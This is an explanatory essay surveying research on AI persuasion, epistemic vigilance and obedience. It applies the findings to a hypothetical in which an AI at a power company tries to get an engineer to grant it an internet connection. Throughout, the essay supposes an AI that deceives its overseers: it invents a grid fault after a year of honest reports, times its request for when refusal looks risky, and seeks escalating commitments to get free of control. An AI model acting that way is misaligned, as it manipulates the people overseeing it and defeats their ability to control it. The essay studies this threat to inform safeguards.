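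Students were much more likely to follow the AI to a wrong answer if they knew its earlier answers had been right. When the researchers confirmed that it had been right about four earlier puzzles, 67 percent of students followed it, compared with 21 percent when they confirmed that it had been wrong about all four. Without that confirmation, a bad record did not make students less likely to follow the AI. In a further experiment, in which the researchers confirmed the right answers, students followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. An AI that had found real faults in the power grid for a year would have an excellent record, so the engineer would have good grounds for trusting it until the false report.

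In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had people set up a website with what seemed to be a helpful assistant but was a model with a hidden goal. The model succeeded in 65 percent of decisions by people without extra protection. Some of these decisions were about giving it access to their files, a request much like those a gatekeeper handles, but these people had not resolved beforehand to keep it out.

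## From a changed opinion to a costly act

When AI beat the elite debaters, it moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Even if an AI could move people's willingness to grant a dangerous request just as far, the number of a company's gatekeepers who would consent would also depend on how unwilling they were to begin with and how much the effect varied among them.

### What a 13-point shift does to refusals

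Suppose gatekeepers' willingness to grant an AI an internet connection follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15. A gatekeeper consents at 50 or above, and scores below zero represent especially firm refusals. The threshold is 40 points, or 2.67 standard deviations, above the mean, so about 4 gatekeepers in 1,000 would consent without hearing any argument.

If an AI then moves everyone up by 13 points, the average rises to 23, the threshold is only 1.8 standard deviations above it, and about 3.6 percent consent. The typical gatekeeper is still far from agreeing, but consent is about nine times as common. In a company with 20 such engineers, the chance that at least one would consent rises from about 7 percent to 52 percent if their decisions are independent.

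The ninefold increase depends on the starting numbers. If the gatekeepers were more determined, with a mean of −20, the same shift would make consent about 47 times as common, but it would still rise only from 1.5 to 72 in a million. Such tiny figures are unreliable for real staff, because real attitudes rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average. Still, the comparison suggests a company may gain more from choosing determined gatekeepers than from making its AI somewhat less persuasive.

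The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. The table keeps the original mean of 10 and the average shift of 13 points but varies how the shift is distributed among people.

| How people move | Share who consent |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.4% |
| The least willing move most (16 points from a start of −5, but 7 points from a start of 40) | 1.2% |
| Everyone moves 13 points | 3.6% |
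| Shifts vary at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points | 14% |
| 80% of people move 4 points and 20% move 49 points | 15% |

The average shift is the same in the last four rows, but consent is more than ten times as common in the last as in the second, so reporting only the average would hide this difference. There is some evidence for both patterns. AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who disagreed most, which fits the second row. The last row looks more like the results of Moore and colleagues, in which about half the participants hardly moved and the rest moved about 44 points.

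Large shifts in belief may also be less common when the AI is arguing for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, large changes in individuals' beliefs were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of an AI persuading a gatekeeper with false claims, because the gatekeepers who matter are those whose beliefs would have to change a lot.

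### When researchers ask people to act

A gatekeeper who comes to agree with the AI still has to act on that view. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this step in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

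AI can therefore get people to act, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18.

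These correlations rest on only eight strategies, so the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. They also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so someone who changed their mind may still have been more likely to sign than someone who didn't. But they do show that a company can't assume the model that shifts opinions furthest is also the most likely to get a signature.

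The results for particular strategies are more useful to a company. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking them for gradually larger commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

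This weakens the case for limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies. Such a limit probably works by reducing the number of facts the AI can supply. If getting people to act depends less on facts than changing their opinions does, the limit may do less to stop an AI from obtaining a signature. The AI could still ask an engineer for one more small commitment in a short message.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. A determined gatekeeper starts out opposed to the request, so the rise in signing probably overstates what an AI could achieve with that person. But an engineer who follows the ban on connections while privately thinking it excessive is more like a supporter who hasn't yet signed. A company could look for this weakness by anonymously surveying its engineers on whether the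 ban makes sense.

Other experiments show how much the kind of act matters. In the conspiracy study, models that raised belief in a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote, while models that lowered belief had a large effect. People may hesitate to repeat a claim they accepted in conversation, though nothing was at stake in these mock posts.

Buying decisions seem easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one product in five was sponsored, so random choices would have been sponsored products 20 percent of the time. People chose sponsored products 22.4 percent of the time when a search page gave those products better placement, and 40.7 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted them while hiding its intent. When the researchers had told participants that the chatbot would promote certain products, more than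 half chose a sponsored one.

All these acts required little effort or money, as did donating up to £1 to charity. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to decisions with higher stakes, such as whether to get vaccinated.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that hid its aim

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change when people have no choice about exposure. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each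 had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

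The effect of hidden persuasion may have been small partly because people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot. At the power company, faults and connections would come up on almost every shift, so an AI with a hidden aim would have many more chances to pursue it. A chatbot that must hide its aim also can't push hard for it, which may be why hidden promotion did worse than open promotion in the shopping experiment too.

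A request for an internet connection is an open attempt at persuasion, so the larger figure is more relevant to a gatekeeper. But 21 more gatekeepers in every 100 would not necessarily consent, because the invented gatekeepers are far from their dividing line. On an ordinary policy question, many people are close to the line, and a modest push is enough to move them across it. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move the gatekeepers by 5.4 points and raise consent from 0.4 percent to only about 1.1 percent. The 13-point shift in the example was more than twice as large, so the ninefold increase may overstate the AI's effect.

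### Elections and social media

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The main difficulty was getting voters to answer. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

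Other figures are similar. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000, or about 0.9 percent, responded. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal Science, reports about the same share in another case, where only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

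Marty Santalucia, a partner at a company that sells the technology, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, saying that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that some talk to the chatbot for hours. But Santalucia also said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if many people received several texts or sent only a brief reply.

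Low reply rates can offset great persuasive skill. If a campaign texts 10,000 voters and 1.7 percent reply, it gets 170 conversations. Even if each were as effective as Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would change only about 36 people's answers to a yes-or-no question.

Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about AI's persuasiveness in conversation, because most advertisements can't answer a voter's objections. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point gain from AI, so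 the results are evidence against a very large effect but little evidence about a small one.

The evidence on foreign propaganda has a similar weakness. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations failed to find an audience, so their results don't show how persuasive the posts would have been to people who read them. The operators were also using much older models.

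When researchers do get voters into a conversation, AI can influence even their choice of candidate. Before recent national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, researchers had AIs talk to voters about the candidates. Tadepalli reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. So real campaigns probably get poor results more because voters don't have these conversations than because their political views can't be changed.

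The best evidence of AI changing minds outside a laboratory is a covert 2025 experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, in which an AI was more persuasive than almost all human users. The researchers stopped the experiment after an ethical backlash, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses those comments, including how the AI's accounts presented their identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the users they answered.

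The experiment fits the election evidence quite well, though the two may seem to conflict. The Reddit users had not agreed to talk to an AI, but they had posted their opinions so that others would challenge them. The AI did not have to win their attention, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. They also lacked a determined gatekeeper's resolve, since they had invited others to change their views.

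### The attention argument

Simon concludes from such evidence that persuasiveness is the "easy" part of influencing people. Getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants sign up for long conversations full of information and trust the AI as a source by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

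Other researchers agree that people are hard to reach. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain hard. In their paper on the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a 14-minute text conversation would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

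AI could still have an advantage in the outside world, even if the argument is correct. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. AI may therefore make campaigning cheaper without making voters any more willing to listen.

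People may also find it harder to ignore AI in future. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target a person's allies and most of the information that person sees, so avoiding it might be impossible. The attention argument, already weak for a gatekeeper, would then become weaker for everyone.

### At the sign-off desk

In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, more than 98 percent of voters never entered a conversation. The engineer at the power company cannot delete a request for a connection as a voter deletes a campaign text, because the engineer is on duty to decide on it. When a company tells an employee to read whatever the AI sends, it removes the protection that voters had in being able to ignore the messages. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion on the people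 who audit them.

| | Paid experiment | Campaign text | Request to a determined gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Paid for | Usually refused | Part of the job |
| Cost of being persuaded | Nothing, or a small sum | A changed vote | Possibly a job, or a disaster |
| Earlier resolve | Usually weak | Often a party loyalty | A decision to refuse this kind of request |
| Who finds out | Researchers, who need no justification | Nobody, as ballots are secret | The employer, who can ask for reasons |

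In the table's first row, the sign-off desk resembles the experiment much more than the election. In the other three rows it resembles neither, and all three give the gatekeeper more reason to refuse. Tadepalli's point about weakly held beliefs therefore still applies to the gatekeeper, but the point about attention does not. The 13-point shift from the laboratory is probably too high an estimate for a determined gatekeeper, while the near-total failure of campaign chatbots greatly understates the risk. No known experiment has combined a captive reader with high stakes and a prior decision to refuse.

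Stakes and accountability can also push the engineer towards approval. If the AI says that a city will lose power within hours, an engineer who refuses may have to explain the blackout. An employer may punish a refusal that caused damage more readily than an approval that did no visible harm. The AI can also choose when to ask, and may wait for a night when refusing looks especially risky. In the petition experiments, by contrast, participants could decline to sign without being held responsible for any harm.

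An engineer who has to decide on a request need not read everything the AI sends. If the company has forbidden all connections while the system is running, the engineer needs to know only that the AI is asking for one, and can refuse without opening its message. This would give the engineer the same protection as a voter who ignores a text. However, the engineer would also refuse a connection that the city really needed, unless someone else could check the fault.

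## Epistemic vigilance: how people guard against being misled

An engineer who does read the AI's message still has some protection, because people have always had to deal with speakers who want something from them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means checking both the source and the content of what others tell them.

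Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's seven authors, has since used the idea to dispute the belief that people are gullible. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, traced that belief from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argued that people are usually too hard to influence, not too easy. If that is right, an AI seeking a false grant has to overcome defences that evolved to deal with self-interested speakers.

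### Why listeners have to filter

People who talk to each other rarely want exactly the same things. Sperber and colleagues point out that a speaker who wants some effect does best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false, so listeners who believed everything would often lose by listening. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier credits the rest of the argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. If listening did more harm than good, people would have evolved to stop, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight. But people rely on what others tell them for almost everything, so they must filter out enough bad messages to benefit overall.

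When interests conflict, communication works only if some signals are hard to fake, and Mercier gives two biological examples. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the display is good evidence to the dogs that they would lose the chase. A human foetus, however, has no reliable way to show how much food it needs, and would always gain by exaggerating. Mother and foetus both produce huge amounts of hormones that work against each other, and no useful information gets through.

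In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier argues that humans became open to far more kinds of message and more careful about them at the same time. He compares humans to omnivores. A rat will try almost anything and so has to watch for poison, whereas a koala eats only eucalyptus leaves. Chimpanzees communicate more the way koalas eat, and usually ignore even a pointing finger. If he is right, someone whose careful thinking breaks down should become more stubborn. Many people expect the opposite because they picture an arms race between liars and listeners, in which listeners started out gullible and become gullible again when they are too tired or distracted to use their newer defences.

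An engineer exhausted at the end of a night shift will believe more of what the AI claims than a rested one would if the arms-race view is right, and less if Mercier is right. But Mercier's prediction is only about belief, and a tired engineer may sign off on the AI's request without believing its claims.

The evolutionary argument also implies only that listeners gain on average, and a single false message could still do a gatekeeper great harm. Suppose an AI reports 500 real faults to an engineer and then invents one to get the connection it wants. The engineer has gained from listening 500 times out of 501, but the last message could do more harm than the others did good. People could hardly have evolved defenses against a speaker like that.

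### What people check

The simplest check is to compare a message with what one already believes. Mercier reports that people's first reaction to the statement "soft soap is edible" is to reject it. Mercier's later paper, *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), adds that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the source or hear good arguments. This check takes little effort, but it can't catch a lie that fits what the listener already believes. If an AI has been finding real faults in the power grid for a year, a made-up fault will seem plausible to the engineer.

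People also weigh arguments. In the laboratory studies that Mercier describes, people who confidently give a wrong answer to a small logical or mathematical problem change it quite easily once someone shows them the correct reasoning. Mercier thinks strong arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind. But those problems contain all the information needed to solve them. Whether the grid has a fault depends on facts outside the conversation, so an engineer can follow every step of an argument without noticing that its premise is made up.

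People also judge the source. Sperber and colleagues divide trustworthiness into competence and benevolence, because a good informant has to know the truth and intend to share it. They write that you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. An AI that asks for a connection is like Joan selling a print, since it may know more about the grid than anyone else in the building but also wants a particular answer.

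Judging each speaker on each topic is hard work, so people often rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had unlimited time to look. More careful judgement of sources starts early in childhood. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and by four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

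People who can't assess an argument and have no reason to trust the speaker can keep their existing view. Mercier's interviewer suggested that people who could no longer tell real videos from fakes, and had no sources they trusted, would stop changing their minds, and Mercier agreed. This is the most useful part of the theory for a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse, because a request that nobody can check should fail by default. The same habit makes people reject many true claims, which Mercier considers the bigger problem today.

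People check a message more carefully when it seems to matter more. Sperber and colleagues expect people to spend almost no effort checking a claim that has no bearing on their lives. Mercier similarly argues that shoppers aren't gullible when a small discount or an appealing advertisement decides their choice between two nearly identical toothpastes. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but objects that being swayed in this way also creates opportunities for manipulation. An AI could exploit this tendency by making an important request look like routine maintenance.

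### Campaigns, cults and prison camps

Much of Mercier's case rests on famous attempts at persuasion that achieved very little. In 2018 Joshua Kalla, who later ran the eight-week chatbot study, and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and campaign contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contacting voters long before the election sometimes had an effect, but it faded before polling day.

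New religious movements are little better at persuading people. In *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (1984) studied the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing recruits. Of about 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979, about 90 percent had no further involvement. About 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later.

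Barker's figures are good evidence against brainwashing, but they are less reassuring about sign-off, because a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly can still grant a request. The 8 percent who joined are therefore a closer parallel to a false grant than the 4 percent who stayed. But they had chosen to attend a workshop, so they were probably much easier to persuade than a determined gatekeeper.

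The word "brainwashing" became popular after the Korean War, when 23 American prisoners chose to go to China instead of returning home. Mercier notes that they were about half a percent of the roughly 4,400 prisoners, and thinks the number of real converts was probably zero. The men had collaborated with their captors to gain favours, or at least had shown less defiance than others, and expected to be court-martialled if they went home. Their captors had used threats and mistreatment, so the case is about coercion more than persuasion, but it shows that people can do some of what their captors want with little change in their beliefs.

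Mercier adds that interrogators get better results by building trust and engaging suspects in discussion than by depriving them of sleep. This fits the theory, because discussion relies on people's openness to reasons, which exhaustion shuts down. A patient, well-informed chatbot also builds trust and engages people in discussion.

All this evidence concerns the kind of persuasion Mercier considers weakest. In the interview, Mercier says that people today receive a flood of messages from sources they often can't identify and can't argue with, so it is sensible to ignore most of what they disagree with. With friends, family and colleagues, who can answer objections, people mostly change their minds when they should. An engineer who has worked beside an AI for a year and can question it at any time is much more like someone talking with a colleague. The failure of campaigns and cults is therefore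 weak evidence of how that engineer would respond.

### Believing by default

In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed a less flattering account, in which people normally assume others are honest and don't consider deception until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts. This usually works well because most people rarely lie. If only one report in 500 is a lie, someone who believes them all will be right 99.8 percent of the time but will miss every lie.

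Suspicion doesn't help much if people have only the speaker's manner to go on. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 judges and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of true statements. At those rates, a feeling that someone is lying is very weak evidence. An engineer who thought a request had a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, and then felt that it was, should raise the estimate only to about 12 percent. Sperber and colleagues add that even trained people find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, and that three-year-old liars can fool adults.

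People do catch lies, but seldom from the liar's behaviour alone. In a 2002 survey by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues, students described a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie. Only about 2 percent had relied solely on the liar's behaviour at the time.

Mercier accepts that people are bad at spotting lies. A New York Journal of Books review of his book *Not Born Yesterday* quotes the line "there are no reliable behavioral cues to lying and deception." He argues that people don't need such cues, because they can ask how a speaker got the information, whether the speaker has been reliable, and whether the speaker's interests match their own. On this view, poor lie detection in a laboratory proves little, because experimenters usually show people a stranger and remove the other information they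 would normally use.

Researchers also disagree about what happens just after someone hears a claim. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented translations from Hopi, such as "a Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal showing whether each was true. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically believe what they read and need effort to reject it.

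Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care about the Hopi word for a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic belief disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognize the situations that call for vigilance if they weren't already paying some attention. They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but keep a low, mostly unconscious watch on everyone nearby and become more alert when someone behaves oddly.

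Levine could accept most of that, since people have to notice a trigger before it can have any effect. The two theories still differ over how much people notice when nothing seems wrong, which is the situation that matters most with an AI that has been honest for a year. A determined gatekeeper, though, at least starts with a reason to be suspicious.

### Obeying without believing

In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest voltage. *Not Born Yesterday* re-examines this and other classic experiments that seem to show people following orders or the crowd, according to UnHerd.

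Mercier replies that the 65 percent figure comes from only one of many versions of the experiment, and that nearly half of the participants had doubts about whether the shocks were real. Among those who had no doubts, only about a quarter continued to the highest shock. Participants also seem to have responded to reasons more than to commands. Using a fixed set of prompts, the experimenter could tell them that the experiment required them to continue or, more forcefully, that they had no choice. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the study decades later, nobody who heard the "no choice" prompt continued.

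These replies weaken the claim that people blindly obey, but the results are still not reassuring for a company. A safeguard that fails with a quarter of people is a poor one. And if people continue because they accept that the work is important, an AI can give them that reason as well as a scientist can. But physical presence mattered a lot. Obedience fell to about one in five when Milgram's experimenter gave instructions by telephone, and a text-only AI would presumably lose some influence for the same reason.

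Studies of nurses come closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because nurses control access to dangerous drugs and have rules about when to refuse. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown caller claiming to be a doctor tell 22 nurses to give a patient an unfamiliar drug. The dose was twice the maximum printed on the label, and hospital policy forbade taking such orders by phone. Twenty-one had started to comply when the researchers stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

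A second study had nearly the opposite result. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson used a drug that nurses knew well and allowed them to talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The nurses in the first study probably had no strong belief that the drug was dangerous, so the order conflicted with little that they believed. Those in the second knew what an overdose would do and could check their judgement with someone else. This fits the theory of vigilance quite well. It also suggests that an engineer's resistance will depend heavily on whether they understand what the AI is asking for.

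No study of this kind shows people obeying an AI, and few gatekeepers would regard an AI as their superior. But the nurses, like the confident gatekeepers in the AI-box games, were poor at predicting what people in their position would do.

### Whether the checks work on an AI

In an interview with 80,000 Hours that predates the largest experiments on AI persuasion, Mercier said "I don't think we should worry" about AI making public debate worse, but admitted to knowing little about language models. One reason was that readers judge an article by who vouches for it and would lose reputation if it were false. The other was people's limited attention, which does not protect a gatekeeper whose job is to read the AI's requests.

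In the same interview, Mercier conceded that a philosopher such as Peter Singer could probably persuade far more people by talking to each reader than by writing books, because he could answer each person's objections. Mercier doubted that anyone could do this for millions of busy people, but the AI has to talk to only one engineer on each shift.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, a psychologist who studies misinformation at the University of Zurich, argue that people have exaggerated AI's effect on elections. But chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by an average of ten points in the Canadian and Polish experiments mentioned earlier, and according to Brewminate, Altay compared these effects to those of experts talking to people one on one. The two positions are consistent because a conversation gives people reasons and a chance to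 question them, which campaigns rarely do.

The experiments do support one prediction of the theory, that people change their minds most when they hear reasons. Chatbots that supplied many facts changed opinions most, and tailoring the arguments to each person added little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and whether the AI's tone was more or less humanlike. Thomas Costello, quoted in Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, concludes that the information persuaded people, rather than any special trust in AI.

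Responding to reasons protects people only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explains that if people can, an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. Yet Costello and colleagues, as described earlier, found no consistent advantage for the truth. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon points out that some of the most persuasive models in another set of experiments were among the least accurate. People in these studies seem to have weighed what looked like evidence without being able to verify it.

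An AI can make more claims in a few minutes than anyone could check in a day. Before language models, a detailed and fluent technical report was some evidence of competence, because few people could write one without understanding the subject. A capable AI can, with almost no effort, write an equally impressive report about a fault that doesn't exist.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that developers, by making chatbots useful, may also give them characteristics that get past people's vigilance, even if nobody intends to deceive. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which the fluency of a model's answers often made people less vigilant, although they could still notice some bias and incoherence. The same paper describes "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other humans come to rely on an AI that seems more competent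 or neutral. An engineer who thinks managers have ignored safety problems for years could be especially open to an AI that reports one.

The engineer probably loses very little by being unable to see an AI's face or hear its voice, because people gain almost nothing from those cues when they try to detect lies.

A more serious problem is that an AI may not face the ordinary consequences of a bad reputation. Sperber and colleagues note that people who deal with each other repeatedly can lose more from a damaged reputation than they gain from a lie. Mercier similarly thinks reputation works because there is someone to punish when information turns out to be false. A company can shut down an AI that lied, but this may not deter an AI that expects to be free by then. Track records are also harder to interpret. If the developer updates the model in March, its accurate reports from January and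 February came from a somewhat different system, even if the name and style are the same. Even with the same model, a year of honest fault reports shows competence but is much weaker evidence of what the AI will do when it wants something.

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects trust in models to fall if they start giving people made-up facts, because people won't keep trusting a source as it becomes less reliable. We would expect the same from the evolutionary argument over many conversations, but this loss of trust doesn't protect people against a first lie.

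### Arguing back

People may also defend themselves less actively against an AI than against a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, instructed to argue for the opposite of whatever the participant thought. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

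This appears to be because people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed by its programming. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to win them over, so we look for weaknesses in what they say. People who don't bother to do this with an AI may accept its arguments without ever deciding to trust it.

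This seems to contradict the study of 955 people, in which it made no significant difference whether they thought the AI was human. The comparison groups may explain why, because Tomaino compared an AI with an ordinary participant, while the other study compared it with a human expert, and people may not argue much with experts either. The topics also differed, and a preference for morning exercise is easier to defend without evidence than a claim about a conspiracy. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling the messages as the work of an AI or of a human expert did not change how persuasive they were. But the participants only read messages, so the result is weak evidence about how people argue back in a conversation.

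Tomaino's participants had nothing at stake, while an engineer responsible for a power grid would have much more reason to look for flaws in an AI's arguments. The engineer also only has to decide whether to grant the AI's request, not change its mind. Still, someone who thinks "there's no point arguing with it" may stop both voicing objections and looking for them. A gatekeeper who has forgotten or never examined the reasons for refusing is probably easier to wear down over many shifts.

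Arguing with a model can expose a person to more persuasion. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a language model's answer to a business problem by challenging it. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. People can often learn something from whether a colleague backs down or becomes less sure when challenged, but the consultants did not get that kind of response. MIT Sloan advises checking a model's answers outside the chat.

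## Whether warning and resolve protect a gatekeeper

A determined gatekeeper always knows that someone is trying to change their mind, and people argue back more when they know this. The gatekeeper also holds a strong view about the request, has committed to an answer in advance and has something to lose by giving in. No known experiment with an AI persuader combines all four conditions, but psychologists have studied each separately.

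### The parts of determination

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people develop *persuasion knowledge*, an understanding of how and why others try to influence them, and respond differently to a message once they recognize it as an attempt to persuade them. Research on *forewarning* supports this. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1977 that people who knew what a speaker was going to argue used the time beforehand to think of objections. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reviewed such studies in 2003 and found that warnings generally made people more resistant to the appeal that followed.

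A strongly held belief can be fragile if nobody has ever challenged it. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that he could easily shake beliefs that almost everyone held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People resisted better if they had first read a weak attack on the belief together with a reply to it. McGuire called this *inoculation*, by analogy with vaccines. An engineer who has always taken the ban on connections for granted may be as unprepared to defend it as the participants who had not been inoculated.

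Committing to an answer also helps. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people judged the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Those who had already written down and signed their own judgements gave in much less often. But an AI can use commitment too, by asking for small approvals that lead to larger ones, as in the petition experiments.

Having something to lose can make people more responsive to the quality of an argument, not just more stubborn. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who expected to take the exam were persuaded more by strong arguments and less by weak ones than students who didn't. High stakes may therefore make an engineer read more carefully, but careful reading won't expose an invented fact.

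Pressure can also backfire. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of *reactance*, people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom try to recover it, often by doing the opposite of what that person wants. An AI that nags could make an engineer more determined to refuse. But the company's ban also restricts the engineer's freedom, and the AI could argue that managers had no right to take the decision about the connection away.

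### What a warning does

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when people know a chatbot's aim. In the study, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

Everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers randomly varied only what people saw around it. Some saw no label, and others saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The rest also received an *intent disclosure*. Their card stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

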